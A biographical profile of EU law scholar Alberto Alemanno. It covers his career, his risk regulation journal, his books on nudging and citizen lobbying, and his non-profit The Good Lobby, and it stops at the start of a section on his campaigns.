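# Alberto Alemanno: EU law scholar and civic advocate

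## Education, court work, university posts and honours

Alberto Alemanno is an Italian legal scholar and civic advocate. He is the Jean Monnet Professor of European Union Law at HEC Paris, a French business school. He built his academic reputation on risk regulation, which is law meant to reduce harm to health, safety, security or the environment, and he founded the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*. He also campaigns for citizen lobbying, in which ordinary people and civil society groups try to influence policy with the methods of professional lobbyists, and he founded The Good Lobby, a non-profit that helps them do this.

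A Jean Monnet professorship, or chair, is a university teaching post in European Union studies that an EU grant programme supports. It is named after Jean Monnet, the French official who helped design the first European institutions after the Second World War. The holder works for the university, not the EU. Alemanno's post has the title "Jean Monnet Professor" in his English faculty profile, HEC Paris' *Alberto Alemanno*, and "titulaire de la chaire Jean Monnet" (holder of the Jean Monnet chair) in the French edition.

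### Training

Alemanno took his first degree, a *laurea* in law with honours, at the University of Turin. He then earned two LL.M.s (master's degrees in law), one in European law at the College of Europe in Bruges and one at Harvard Law School. His PhD, in international law and economics, is from Bocconi University in Milan. HEC Paris also lists the International Teachers Programme at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, a course for business school teachers.

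HEC gives no years for the four degrees. A course-listing site (Coursalytics' *Alberto Alemanno*) and a directory of public speakers (SpeakerHub's *Alberto Alemanno*) give years that differ by one or two for every degree, so neither is much use. The College of Europe records an affiliation with Bocconi from 2002 to 2005, which is the closest to a firm date and presumably covers most of the doctorate. Both listing sites put the Harvard degree in the same period, so he seems to have taken it while working on the PhD.

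His early articles deal with subjects he kept writing about for the next decade. In 2003 he wrote in an Italian journal on the free movement of goods and its conflicts with fundamental rights, and in a Spanish one on the EU court's British American Tobacco judgment. A year later the *Harvard International Law Journal* published his article on a World Trade Organization (WTO) ruling about hormones. In it, he asked whether the European Community, the EU's legal predecessor, could be liable in its own courts for failing to carry out a WTO decision.

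Ashoka, an organisation that supports social entrepreneurs, has published a longer account of these years. According to this account, the labour disputes of industrial Turin, in which his parents took part, pushed him towards law. During his doctorate he noticed that academics, campaigners, officials and companies were often working on the same risks without talking to one another. The account fits what he did later, but its source was almost certainly Alemanno himself.

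### The New York bar and the Luxembourg clerkship

He qualified as an attorney in New York in 2004, according to *Alberto Alemanno*, a profile by Georgetown University's health-law centre, the O'Neill Institute, and the European Law Blog, an academic blog on EU law. Neither source mentions him practising there. An American LL.M. is a common way for lawyers with European degrees to become eligible for the New York bar.

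From 2005 to 2009 Alemanno worked in Luxembourg as a law clerk at the Court of Justice of the European Union. HEC Paris and the College of Europe both give these dates. According to the European Law Blog, he worked at both of the institution's courts, the General Court and the Court of Justice. The General Court hears most of the cases that companies and individuals bring against EU bodies. The Court of Justice hears appeals from the General Court and answers national judges' questions about what EU law means.

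A law clerk in Luxembourg, or *référendaire*, is a lawyer who researches cases and drafts documents for a judge. The job is more influential than the word "clerk" suggests, because a clerk may write the first draft of a text that the judges then debate. But the judges decide, and the published judgments list them and not their clerks, so outsiders can't tell which cases Alemanno worked on or what he contributed. Neither HEC nor the College of Europe names the judges who employed him.

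The work he published under his own name in those years is easier to trace, and much of it comments on the EU courts. In October 2008 he wrote for the American Society of International Law on a ruling that refused damages to businesses affected by the trade dispute between the EU and the United States over bananas. That year he and S. Mahieu also examined how the courts review the scientific opinions of the European Food Safety Authority. In a December 2009 article in the *European Law Journal*, he considered what would happen once judges had to deal with Better Regulation, the European Commission's rules for consultation, impact assessment and review in lawmaking.

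Alemanno continued to write about the Court of Justice after he left it. HEC Paris lists two long articles of his in the *Common Market Law Review*: a 2014 article with O. Stefan on openness at the Court, subtitled "Toppling a Taboo", and a 2017 article with L. Pech on the reform of the EU's court system.

### HEC Paris and the visiting posts

HEC Paris dates Alemanno's Jean Monnet professorship from 2011, and as his employer it is probably the more reliable source. Some biographical accounts give 2009, but he left Luxembourg and started teaching at the school as an associate professor that year, so the earlier date probably comes from confusing the two events. In 2010 he convened HEC's first workshop on regulation, which examined emergency rules under the threat of catastrophe, using that year's volcanic ash crisis as the case. He has taught EU law, international economic law, EU affairs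 and global risk regulation at the school to undergraduates, master's students and executives.

The visiting posts are harder to verify. There are many of them, and his biographies share so much wording that they often agree only because they reuse the same text.

Two of his teaching posts began while he was still a clerk. HEC Paris lists him at the University of St Gallen in Switzerland from 2006 to 2016 and at the College of Europe from 2007 to the present. HEC's separate list of appointments gives 2015 to 2020 for the College of Europe, but those dates are incomplete, because the College currently names him as a visiting professor. His course there, "Public Integrity and Ethics in the EU", runs for six hours, which shows how little teaching a visiting professorship can involve.

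Sources disagree on when Alemanno was at Georgetown University in Washington. The College of Europe lists 2010 to 2012, while HEC Paris lists 2011 to 2014. Georgetown's own record mostly supports HEC's dates. According to its O'Neill Institute, he has been a scholar there since 2011 and taught global risk regulation at the law school as an adjunct professor until 2014. The institute does not say when he began teaching, so he could have started in 2010, but the College of Europe's end date of 2012 is too early.

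He was Global Professor of Law at New York University (NYU) School of Law, where he set up a legal clinic jointly with HEC Paris. HEC and the College of Europe both date the appointment from 2014 to 2018. A 2013 start date also appears elsewhere. The 2014 date is better supported, although neither school hosted the appointment.

Alemanno's post at the University of Tokyo is the least settled. HEC Paris now dates it from 2014 to the present, but an older edition of HEC Paris' *Alberto Alemanno* gives 2014 to 2020 in one paragraph and calls him a permanent visiting professor in another. The College of Europe gives 2015 to the present. The University of Tokyo's faculty entry, *ALEMANNO, Alberto*, lists one course, "Science, Technology and Public Policy", in 2015, and no title or starting date. The university's announcement of a talk he gave in Tokyo in January 2024, *The 141st STIG PoP Seminar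 "Long-term Risks and Future Generations"* (2024), introduced him as a professor from HEC Paris and did not mention a post at Tokyo. He clearly taught there in 2015. His other institutions report that he still holds a permanent visiting post, which Tokyo's own pages neither confirm nor rule out.

HEC also lists shorter stays at MGIMO University in Moscow (2011 to 2013), at LUISS in Rome (2012 in one part of the profile, 2013 in another) and at the University of Amsterdam (2017).

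Since 2023 his visiting posts have been research fellowships, which he has used for a single project. The Institute for Human Sciences (IWM) in Vienna named him one of eight Europe's Futures Fellows for the academic year 2023/24 in a press release, IWM (2023). The cohort's common theme was how to resist authoritarian tendencies in the EU and its neighbourhood. The IWM's date is correct and matches HEC's own list of appointments, although HEC's biography dates the fellowship to 2022–2023.

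His project was titled "How to Make the European Union a People's Project". According to the summary in IWM's *Alberto Alemanno*, after seventy years of integration EU citizens still have almost no way to say they want the Union to change direction, or to hold its institutions to account. The treaties have recognised citizen participation as a source of legitimacy since the Lisbon reform (in force since 2009), yet in his view little has changed in practice. He blames the lack of a party system and a public sphere that span the whole EU electorate, as they do in national democracies. He was to use the fellowship to examine existing reform proposals and add new ones.

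He continued the project at Harvard, where he was in residence at the Minda de Gunzburg Center for European Studies for the autumn semester of 2024, according to the centre's *Visiting Scholars 2024-2025*. On 6 November he presented the work in progress at its weekly seminar, which the centre announced in *How to Make Europe a People's Project* (2024). During the same period he was also a Democracy Visiting Fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School's Ash Center for Democratic Governance and Innovation.

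The Ash fellowship appears to be over. HEC Paris dates it 2024 to 2026 but still describes him as a current non-resident fellow, and the College of Europe also describes him as a current fellow. Fellowships at the centre run from 1 August to 31 July. The list of current fellows in the Ash Center's *Reimagining Democracy Visiting Fellowships* already covers 2026–27 and does not include him. Neither does the centre's directory of staff and fellows, *Our Team*. He most likely finished on 31 July 2026, and the biographies have not been updated.

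As of December 2026, the posts that host institutions themselves confirm are Alemanno's professorship at HEC, his visiting professorship at the College of Europe and his affiliation with the O'Neill Institute as a scholar. He probably holds a post in Tokyo as well. HEC also describes him as a fellow of the Rutgers Institute for Corporate Social Innovation in the United States.

### Honours

Alemanno's awards follow his career fairly closely. They were mostly for articles and teaching until about 2014, and mostly for civic work from 2015.

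Alemanno has received two awards for risk scholarship from the Society for Risk Analysis, an international association of risk researchers. He won its 2005 best paper award in risk science and law, and in 2011 he received the Chauncey Starr award for young risk analysts, named after an American engineer who pioneered the comparison of technological risks and benefits. He has also chaired the society's group on risk policy and law and served as an elected member of its European board. These dates and titles come from HEC Paris, not the society.

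Alemanno won the 2001 Freshfields prize for the best Italian business law student. In 2013 the European Communities Trade Mark Association gave its prize for the best article on intellectual property to his analysis of plain tobacco packaging under EU intellectual property law.

St Gallen gave Alemanno its Outstanding Teacher Award in 2012 and 2014, according to HEC Paris. HEC also lists two of its own awards for 2014, a "Prize for Pedagogical Innovation" and a "Foundation Award for Teaching Innovation". These may well be the same prize, because the French name of the second is the *Prix de la Fondation HEC pour l'Innovation Pédagogique*. HEC gave him the Foundation award for "Understanding Europe", a free online course he launched in 2014. More than 300,000 people took part in the first edition, according to the Schwab Foundation's *Alberto Alemanno*.

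Most of the civic honours admit a person to a network rather than judge a particular piece of work. The World Economic Forum, which organises the annual Davos meeting, made him a Young Global Leader in 2015. Its profile, *Alberto Alemanno*, confirms the year and stresses his effort to connect academic research with policy and his founding of The Good Lobby. The BMW Foundation added him to its Responsible Leaders in 2018. He also became a European Young Leader, in 2013 according to Ashoka and in 2014 according to the Schwab Foundation.

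The Ashoka fellowship, which HEC Paris dates to 2019, is the most fully explained of his honours. Ashoka selects people for an idea that could change how a social problem is handled, and his was that lobbying could become an ordinary civic activity. Ashoka considered The Good Lobby distinctive because it drew on the skills of citizens of all kinds, while similar intermediaries only connect law firms with charities. Ashoka backs the people it writes about, so its profile is better evidence of why it chose him than of what The Good Lobby achieved.

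His 2022 award from the Schwab Foundation for Social Entrepreneurship, a sister body of the World Economic Forum, has at least three names. The foundation calls it "Social Innovators of the Year (2022)". The College of Europe and HEC's list of honours use "Social Innovation Thought Leader of the Year", which HEC's biography shortens, apparently by mistake, to "Social Innovation of the Year". The first two are probably compatible, with "Social Innovators of the Year" naming the whole group of winners and "Thought Leader" his category within it. The foundation's wording is safer to use. Its profile describes him as the founder of The Good Lobby, which it classes as a non-profit social enterprise.

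In 2025 Project Syndicate, which distributes opinion articles to newspapers around the world, put him on its first list of Forward Thinkers. HEC Paris links the honour to his efforts to apply research to policy. Project Syndicate also regularly publishes his articles.

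## The risk regulation journal and the main books

Alemanno defines risk regulation broadly. In *The Birth of the European Journal of Risk Regulation*, the founding editorial of his journal, Alemanno (2010) applied the term to laws against any threat, "industrial or natural, voluntary or involuntary". The word "voluntary" extends the definition beyond chemical spills and contaminated food to smoking, drinking and poor diet, which are the subject of much of his later work.

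Tobacco packaging is an example of how this kind of law comes about. Scientists measure the disease and early death that smoking causes, and they also study how smokers react to what they see on a pack. Alemanno discussed the use of such behavioural evidence in his 2012 article "Nudging Smokers".

The evidence doesn't settle what to do about the hazard. A legislature can tax cigarettes, restrict where shops display them or change the pack, and choosing means weighing health against trade, property and personal freedom. A 2014 EU directive required, among other things, a combined health warning covering 65% of the front and back of every pack. Tobacco companies challenged the directive, and the Court of Justice upheld it in May 2016. Without redoing the science, judges in such cases ask whether the EU had the power to act and whether the measure goes further than its aim requires, a test called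 proportionality.

Governments sometimes lose at this last stage. Alemanno's case note on the HOB-vín judgment, in the first 2013 issue of the European Journal of Risk Regulation, is subtitled "A Failed Attempt to Standardise the Visual Imagery, Packaging and Appeal of Alcohol Products".

### The journal

Alemanno announced the journal in December 2009 with a call for papers, *A New Journal ("European Journal of Risk Regulation")* (Alemanno, 2009). He gave two main reasons for it. The EU was becoming a global regulator in practice, because its rules on health, safety and the environment had effects far beyond Europe. These rules had also become the most widespread form of regulation in the EU's internal market, so people could learn a lot about European integration by studying them.

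Alemanno wanted practitioners as well as theorists, so he recruited the heads of the legal offices at the EU's food safety, chemicals and medicines agencies to the first editorial board. The board also included lawyers from commercial firms and the head of the German chemical industry association's Brussels office. This mix, unusual for a law journal, gave the editors good access to people who write and apply the rules, and also put regulators on the same board as an industry they regulate.

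The Berlin publisher Lexxion released the journal's first issue in spring 2010. Montin (2010) described the launch event of 22 March in *New publication about European risk regulation*, a post on a blog about regulatory reform. Participants discussed how regulators should deal with public fears, whether or not science supports them, and Montin thought public health was the hardest area.

The European Journal of Risk Regulation published its first issue in 2010. Its volume numbers are consistent with that date, since volume 4 appeared in 2013 and volume 7 in 2016. Cambridge University Press, the present publisher, describes the journal on its page as "connecting scholars and practitioners since 2009". The earlier date probably refers to the call for papers, since the board already existed by then.

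The last issue of the European Journal of Risk Regulation published by Lexxion was the fourth of 2016, and Alemanno wrote its editorial. Its contents list gives a fair idea of the journal's range by then. A special section on the sharing economy included articles on food sharing and peer-to-peer lending, and separate pieces covered cross-border surrogacy, carbon trading, restrictions on blood donation and the trade effects of Brexit.

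Cambridge took over the journal on 1 January 2017. For the first issue there, Alemanno asked the editorial board members how they came to the field, how they would define it, and where they thought it should go. He received twenty short pieces in reply. He also urged researchers to engage with the world outside academia, at a time when he saw politicians and conspiracy theorists attacking the factual basis of public policy.

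The journal is now open access, and HEC Paris still names Alemanno as editor-in-chief. In 2024, Cambridge University Press's *Editorial board* listed several of his co-authors and co-editors, including Anne-Lise Sibony, Amandine Garde, Adam Burgess, Enrico Bonadio and Alessandro Spina.

### From food to lifestyle

Alemanno wrote two of his seven main books himself. The other five are collections he edited, with most chapters written by other scholars, so their arguments are only partly his.

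| Book | Year | His role | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trade in Food* | 2007 | Author | Cameron May |
| *Governing Disasters* | 2011 | Editor | Edward Elgar |
| *Regulating Lifestyle Risks* | 2014 | Editor, with Amandine Garde | Cambridge University Press |
| *Nudge and the Law* | 2015 | Editor, with Anne-Lise Sibony | Hart |
| *Lobbying for Change* | 2017 | Author | Icon Books |
| *Reinventing Legal Education* | 2018 | Editor, with Lamin Khadar | Cambridge University Press |
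| *Citizen Participation in Democratic Europe* | 2021 | Editor, with James Organ | ECPR Press / Rowman & Littlefield |

HEC Paris lists several more books, including a handbook of risk studies, a collection on plain packaging and intellectual property, and a volume on public scholarship.

*Trade in Food* compares how the European Community and the WTO regulated food, and how judges in each system reviewed the rules. The subject follows from his early article on the WTO hormones ruling. The Community had banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the WTO's judges found that it had not based the ban on a proper risk assessment. The same food rule can therefore be lawful in one system but not the other, depending on how much scientific support the judges demand.

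In *Governing Disasters*, Alemanno examined decisions that officials must make before the evidence is available. He addressed the same subject in his 2010 workshop at HEC on the volcanic ash crisis, when an eruption in Iceland led authorities to close much of Europe's airspace.

*Regulating Lifestyle Risks* also followed a 2012 HEC workshop on the same subject. It covers alcohol, tobacco and unhealthy diets. People bring these risks on themselves, at least in part, through choices they repeat for years. A government that wants to interfere therefore has to explain why it should, and the EU also has to explain why the matter shouldn't be left to national governments. Alemanno's own chapter examined how behavioural research could help prevent non-communicable diseases such as cancer and heart disease. His next book extended that question to EU law as a whole.

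### Nudge and the Law

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the word "nudge" in 2008. They used it to mean a change in how a choice is presented that predictably alters people's behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing the economic incentives. Most of the debate that followed was American or British. Alemanno and Sibony, an EU law scholar at the University of Louvain, wanted a European version of the debate, and Sunstein wrote the foreword to their book.

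Sibony and Alemanno's opening chapter, *The Emergence of Behavioural Policy-Making*, starts from four findings in psychology. People put things off and stick with what they already have. Framing affects their choices, so more of them choose surgery when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% death rate. They copy each other, and they handle probabilities badly. A law that assumes otherwise will probably miss its target. Nudges can also be cheap. In a British trial, text messages that addressed people by name got more of them to pay their court fines. The researchers estimated that using such messages nationally would bring in an extra £30 million a year and save 150,000 bailiff visits.

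The state can use law to stop companies from nudging their customers, or to nudge people itself. An airline, for example, might tick the travel insurance box on its website in advance, knowing that many buyers will leave it ticked. A 2011 EU directive prohibits this, and Sibony and Alemanno call such rules "counter-nudging". When the state itself nudges, for example through a law presuming that people consent to donate their organs unless they object, they call it "pure public nudging". They think courts and critics should judge this more strictly than counter-nudging, because its only justification is that it makes people better off, while counter-nudging can also protect their freedom to choose.

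The distinction is useful, but many policies fit both categories. A large warning on a cigarette pack counters the tobacco industry's own design and also steers the smoker. The editors accept that the distinction may not be absolute.

They think lawmakers mostly don't need new legal instruments to use any of this. Ordinary statutes and administrative guidance are enough to set a different default, shorten a form, or make companies disclose less information more clearly. The exception is a default that a company has reasons to undo. If the law says that bank accounts come without an overdraft, a bank can slip an opt-out form into the stack of papers a new customer signs. Sibony and Alemanno admit that existing legal techniques deal poorly with this.

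American and EU law also treat nudges differently. In 2012 a US federal appeals court struck down graphic warnings on cigarette packs. Sibony and Alemanno described the American approach as allowing such warnings if they count as information but not if they count as a nudge, because the constitution limits the government's power to force companies to speak. They saw no reason to expect the same rule in Europe.

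The harder questions for EU law are about legality and control. In *Nudging Legally*, Alemanno and Spina (2014) tested nudging against the principles that officials need a legal basis for their actions, must act impartially and are subject to judicial review. An official who redesigns a form may never issue a decision that anybody could challenge in court. The Regulatory Review's *Behavioral Science in the Regulatory State* summarises their position as being that this kind of regulation influences and persuades people, whereas ordinary law coerces them, and that checks on it are even more necessary because it is discreet.

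In a Verfassungsblog post, *Nudge and the European Union* (2015), Alemanno described a further problem specific to the EU. The EU has almost no direct contact with its citizens, because national governments run taxation, welfare, schools and most public health. Nudging also assumes some agreement on what is good for people, but the EU contains several competing national ideas of the good citizen. He expected Europeans to object more to paternalism from Brussels than to paternalism as such. He was still hopeful that nudging might let the EU intervene more lightly and get its officials into the habit of testing policies before adopting them.

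The sharpest disagreement in the book is about autonomy. Contributor Anne van Aaken argues that nudges that work on fast, unreflective thinking are a subtle form of manipulation, and that behavioural measures fail the proportionality test. In *Epilogue*, Alemanno and Sibony reply with an analogy from competition law, where judges ask how much competition a market could reasonably have had before deciding that a company restricted it. They say autonomy should be assessed the same way. Hardly anyone reads 68 pages of terms and conditions before buying a song online, so a rule that replaces them with a few icons does not reduce the buyer's autonomy.

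The editors go on to propose a different idea of autonomy, as the freedom to decide which choices deserve careful thought. A pension default that most people never notice doesn't interfere with this freedom, but a prompt that makes them stop and think does. Critics of nudging usually worry most about the nudges people can't detect, so the proposal reverses their ranking. It works well for the song but is less convincing where people differ widely in how much thought they would have given to a decision, and the editors concede that such cases are hard to assess.

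Reviewers liked the book. Esposito (2015), in a long review also titled *Nudge and the Law*, called it a valuable reference point for European scholars and sided with the editors on autonomy. Sunstein's standard is that a nudge should leave people better off "as judged by themselves", but Esposito pointed out that people often make no judgment at all. On narrower points, he thought the editors were wrong to reject "behavioural analysis of law" as a name for the field, and he regretted that a book on EU law had no chapter on competition, one of the Union's main policies. The bookseller Akademika also quotes praise from Qi Zhou, who recommended the book "unreservedly", and from Philipp Hacker, who found its contributions "important and novel". Booksellers choose such quotes to sell books, so these are weak evidence of what the two reviewers thought overall.

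### Fake news, private data and AI

Alemanno came to work on technology mainly through this interest in how companies steer people. *Nudge and the Law* has two chapters on data protection and privacy, and in the opening chapter he and Sibony ask whether a travel website should be allowed to raise a fare each time the same customer comes back to check it.

In 2018 Alemanno published two articles in his own journal, the European Journal of Risk Regulation. "How to Counter Fake News?", the editorial of the March issue, set out a taxonomy of possible responses. It continued the concern about facts in politics that he had raised when the journal moved to Cambridge. "Big Data for Good" is about opening data held by private companies so that it can benefit the public. The nudging book had presented consumer data mostly as something companies could use against consumers, but in this article he treated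 privately held data as a resource that the public ought to share in.

Other scholars have since written about artificial intelligence in the journal. In *Risks Without Rights?*, Megale and Rangone (2025) examine how the EU AI Act, the Union's main law on artificial intelligence, deals with the use of AI in law and rule-making. Nicoletta Rangone had earlier co-written a chapter of *Nudge and the Law*.

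### Lobbying for Change

Alemanno wrote *Lobbying for Change* for people outside universities, and tells the reader, "This is not an academic book". He starts from the familiar complaint that elected governments seem to listen mostly to big business and wealthy interest groups. He thinks voting and standing for office are becoming less effective, so he argues that citizens should learn to lobby.

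Alemanno defines lobbying as persuading people in power to care about an issue. Companies pay professionals to do it, and he argues that ordinary people would be more equal in politics if more of them knew how to use the same methods. He distinguishes lobbying from activism, such as marching to show anger, and thinks that going to the officials who can change a rule is more likely to change the system. He adds that lobbying for a cause is good for the lobbyist's health and sense of belonging.

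Most of the book is a practical guide in ten steps. According to Aubin (2017), in *Book Review*, a piece for the London School of Economics' book review blog, it helps a reader to:

- choose a cause, which Alemanno calls a "battle"
- research it and gather evidence
- learn how the legislative process works
- map the stakeholders, meaning the people with power over the issue or an interest in it.

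The preparation takes much of the effort. A parent who wants cleaner air outside a school, for example, has to find out whether the city, the national government or the EU sets the pollution limit, because even a good argument won't work if it goes to the wrong office.

Alemanno illustrates the guide with real campaigns. *Lobbying for Change*, a page from his own organisation, The Good Lobby, mentions a successful challenge to Facebook's use of private data and the end of mobile roaming charges in the EU. These cases show that citizens can win, but a book meant to encourage people will naturally favour campaigns that worked, so the cases don't show how often citizens succeed.

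Aubin recommended the book warmly but raised a serious concern that the people who most need change may be the least able to do the research the guide requires. She thought activism was easier for them to take up. She considered whether people with skills and time could lobby for those without, but pointed out that a new group of representatives would then be deciding what is best for everybody else, which is close to the problem Alemanno set out to solve. Her objection carries some weight because she was a sympathetic reader. She worked in public affairs at the university and had interviewed Alemanno about the book two months earlier, in Alemanno and Aubin (2017), *Lobbying for change as a new theory and practice of active citizenship*.

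The two later collections address parts of this problem. *Reinventing Legal Education* examines how legal clinics, where law students work on real cases under supervision, are changing the teaching and practice of law in Europe. Clinics can supply some of the expertise that Aubin thought poorer citizens would lack. In *Citizen Participation in Democratic Europe*, Alemanno and Organ turned from the individual lobbyist to the institutions and what the EU should do next to give citizens a say between elections. Alemanno's chapter makes the theoretical case for such participation.

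## The Good Lobby, the legal clinic and public campaigns

Alemanno was training students to lobby several years before *Lobbying for Change* offered similar lessons to the general public. In 2013 he set up the EU Public Interest Clinic in Paris as a joint project of HEC Paris and NYU School of Law. The European Law Blog lists it as the EU Regulatory Policy Clinic, probably an earlier name. Other European clinics mostly gave legal aid to individuals, but this one worked for non-profits and citizens' groups that wanted to influence EU policy. In a December 2017 Q&A with NYU Law, Alemanno called it the first to do so.

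Students from the two schools worked for these clients free of charge and attended a weekly seminar on how the EU makes decisions. They requested documents from EU institutions, drafted complaints and legislation, and wrote briefs for court cases in which their clients were not parties. Alemanno says that by the end of 2017 the clinic had served more than 15 organisations, including Amnesty International and Wikipedia, in over 20 projects. Lamin Khadar, his co-editor on *Reinventing Legal Education*, was its executive director in the early years. NYU Law now lists Daria Sartori, a human rights lawyer, as executive director.

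The clinic filed a complaint about unpaid internships in Belgium on behalf of one client, the European Youth Forum, a federation of youth organisations. The complaint went to the European Committee of Social Rights, which monitors a treaty on social rights and is not an EU body. The committee eventually found against Belgium. Ashoka says the complaint was about internships at the European Parliament and led the Parliament to ban unpaid ones, but this seems to confuse two different things, since the complaint was against the Belgian state.

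### The Disinformation Review complaint

The clinic's best-documented case is about the *Disinformation Review*, a weekly list of news stories that the EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS), considered false and favourable to the Kremlin. A small EEAS team compiled the list. EU leaders had asked for the team in 2015 to counter Russian disinformation campaigns.

Alemanno began by asking the EEAS for documents showing how the team defined disinformation, chose its partners and reported its findings, and for its letters to other EU institutions. The EEAS replied that it had no such documents. He asked again, arguing that their absence was itself bad administration. This time the EEAS sent him a statement from the project's website. A story counted as disinformation if it was factually false and in line with the usual pro-Kremlin messages, whether or not the outlet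 had any link to Russia or meant to deceive. The team chose partners case by case and did not routinely contact the outlets it listed. The *Alberto Alemanno* page on AsktheEU, a public website for requesting EU documents, dates one EEAS reply to 27 September 2017 and classes the request as "partially successful".

Two students, Justine Brogi and Maxime Fischer-Zernin, then wrote a complaint under the supervision of Alemanno and Paige Morrow. Alemanno filed it in spring 2018 with the European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration by EU institutions and makes non-binding recommendations. Alemanno, Brogi and colleagues (2018) argued that an EU body makes an official statement when it calls an article disinformation, so it needs a public method, must give reasons, and should let the publisher respond. They cited *De Gelderlander*, a Dutch newspaper that the project had listed and then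 removed after a legal complaint. They wanted the EEAS to publish its method and create a way for outlets to reply, or close the project.

The EEAS's replies support the procedural part of the complaint, because they show that the team was judging publishers without written rules. The complaint's other claim, that the list violated freedom of expression, is harder to show. The EEAS didn't stop anyone from publishing, although an official accusation could make editors more cautious. The Ombudsman does not appear to have published a decision on the complaint, and the EEAS did not close the project.

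### From eLabEurope to The Good Lobby

Alemanno also founded and ran eLabEurope, which the European Law Blog describes as a "civic start up". It promoted evidence-based advocacy in EU policymaking and trained lawyers to work in the public interest. The Good Lobby took on much the same aims but opened the work to people outside law schools.

Alemanno established The Good Lobby in Brussels in 2015, according to the organisation's profile of him. It began as a non-profit run by volunteers. He made the case for it in a November 2016 article in *Citizens Empowerment* (Alemanno 2016). He estimated that 30,000 corporate lobbyists worked in Brussels, while non-profits were short of staff and had trouble reaching citizens. He wrote that many Europeans had professional skills they could lend to a cause, and that American organisations such as the Taproot Foundation already matched business volunteers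 with charities, but that nobody was doing this systematically for EU policy.

The same article calls him "a co-founder" and "one of its founders" without naming another. The Good Lobby's *Meet the Team* lists only him as founder. Somebody else was probably involved at the start, but the organisation doesn't publicly identify a second founder. Other people now run much of it. Evlin Kavak is chief operations officer, Federico Anghelé directs the Milan office and Alfredo Gazpio directs the Madrid office. Laurent Pech, a law professor who has written with Alemanno about the EU courts, directs a branch called The Good Lobby Profs.

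### How it works

A civil society group comes to The Good Lobby with a problem, such as a draft law it wants to change but can't analyse. The Good Lobby forms a team from its volunteers, who include academics, lawyers, students and corporate lobbyists. The team might gather data, write a policy brief or draft a directive. The civil society group then does the lobbying itself.

Ashoka puts the output at about 60 projects a year since 2016, about six of which have a significant effect on European policy. The Good Lobby's own count is lower. Its entry in the EU's lobbying register, as republished by the website LobbyFacts, lists 114 matching projects since 2018. The entry's financial data cover 2020, so if the project count dates from about the same time, the average is roughly 40 a year. Either figure is small next to 30,000 lobbyists. Matching can help a group on a particular file, but it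 can't do much about the overall imbalance.

The Good Lobby runs training workshops based on the ten steps in *Lobbying for Change*, and about 1,100 people took part in the first few years from 2017. Ashoka reports that a typical workshop produces five or six projects, including journalism and public campaigns as well as lobbying. The Good Lobby's one-week summer academy brings together campaigners, officials, academics and corporate lobbyists, about 350 of whom have joined the network from which it recruits volunteers. The organisation also holds an annual awards ceremony in Brussels for successful citizen lobbying.

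More recently, The Good Lobby has also put pressure on companies. A firm can promise to cut its emissions while its trade association fights climate laws, and an investor who looks only at the firm's emissions will miss this. The Good Lobby Tracker compares the standards and ratings that investors and companies can use to judge corporate political activity. In *4 ideas on how businesses can be responsible for political lobbying*, Alemanno (2022) called for mandatory rules covering what he calls a company's "democracy footprint". He expected companies to soon find it in their own interest to ask for such rules. *Why lobbying should be included in ESG ratings* (Vanham, 2023), published in *Fortune*, featured his case for counting lobbying in the scores that investors use to assess companies' environmental, social and governance record.

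### Offices, legal form and money

The Good Lobby has teams in Brussels, Milan, Paris and Madrid. The World Economic Forum's *The Good Lobby* lists Bilbao instead of Madrid and adds Brazil and Japan. The Japanese office appears to be a partner, since the staff page shows its two people under another organisation, Makaira.

The Good Lobby's descriptions of itself do not identify its legal form under Belgian law. It registered with the EU as a non-governmental organisation and called itself a "non-profit civic start-up". Its profile of Alemanno says that he has since turned it into a social enterprise, an organisation that uses business methods for a social purpose.

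It joined the Transparency Register, the EU's register of lobbyists, on 11 May 2017. For 2020 it declared lobbying costs of €9,999 and one lobbyist working 25% of full time, though it added that 3% would be more realistic. LobbyFacts automatically flags costs below €10,000 as possibly improbable for an organisation whose lobbyists have European Parliament passes. Alemanno held one from August 2018 to August 2019.

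In the same entry, The Good Lobby wrote, "We do not lobby ourselves", but it listed reform of the Transparency Register among its policy aims and an open letter asking the EU's top court to stream its hearings among its campaigns. These activities count as lobbying under Alemanno's own definition in *Lobbying for Change*.

The register entry lists no funders. The Milan office employs people to raise money from individuals and institutions, so donations and grants presumably pay for part of the work. The World Economic Forum says that The Good Lobby's methods have "generated €3 million in advocacy advice", but this seems to be an estimate of what the volunteers' time was worth, not income.

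### "The Lobbying for Good Movement"

Alemanno makes his fullest argument for this work in *The Lobbying for Good Movement*, an article addressed largely to non-profits and their donors. It appeared in the Winter 2024 issue of Stanford Social Innovation Review, whose Spanish edition translated it as *Reivindicar el cabildeo* ("Reclaiming lobbying").

Alemanno argues that non-profits have left lobbying to business because they think it is dirty, and that even those who lobby prefer to call it advocacy. In the United States, 31% of non-profits report having done any advocacy in the past five years. In 2000, 74% reported ever having lobbied. The two questions cover different periods, so the real decline is probably smaller than the gap between these figures.

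Governments usually respond to corporate influence by restricting lobbyists, for example with registration duties and spending limits. Alemanno thinks this backfires because the rules discourage non-profits, while wealthy interests switch to methods the rules don't cover, such as paying for campaigns that look like grassroots movements. He would rather help everyone else gain access. He argues that restrictions also invite challenges based on free speech, and cites *Citizens United*, the 2010 ruling in which the US Supreme Court struck down limits on companies' election spending. This example is weak, because the damage he describes came from removing a limit.

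His most original proposal is a lobbying version of legal aid, in which the state would pay professional lobbyists to represent causes that couldn't afford them. This would go well beyond what volunteers can provide. The money could come from a tax on corporate lobbying, like the one US senator Elizabeth Warren proposed in her presidential campaign, with rates of up to 75% on the largest budgets. He also discusses former US labour secretary Robert Reich's idea of giving each voter publicly funded vouchers, worth perhaps $100 a year, to pass on to organisations that lobby for causes they support.

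Alemanno also criticises charitable foundations, many of which say they want to change whole systems but forbid their grantees to lobby, often because they misread the law. Foundations also struggle to measure results, because a new law usually has many authors and takes years to pass. He suggests that they judge whether a grantee can plan and carry out a campaign, instead of counting meetings or laws. He admits that there is still little evidence that building this capacity, which is The Good Lobby's main service, leads to lasting improvement.

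### Barroso and Goldman Sachs

HEC Paris credits Alemanno with designing reforms that the EU adopted. The official documents on his best-known campaigns support a weaker claim, that he and others called for changes that the EU later made, at least in part.

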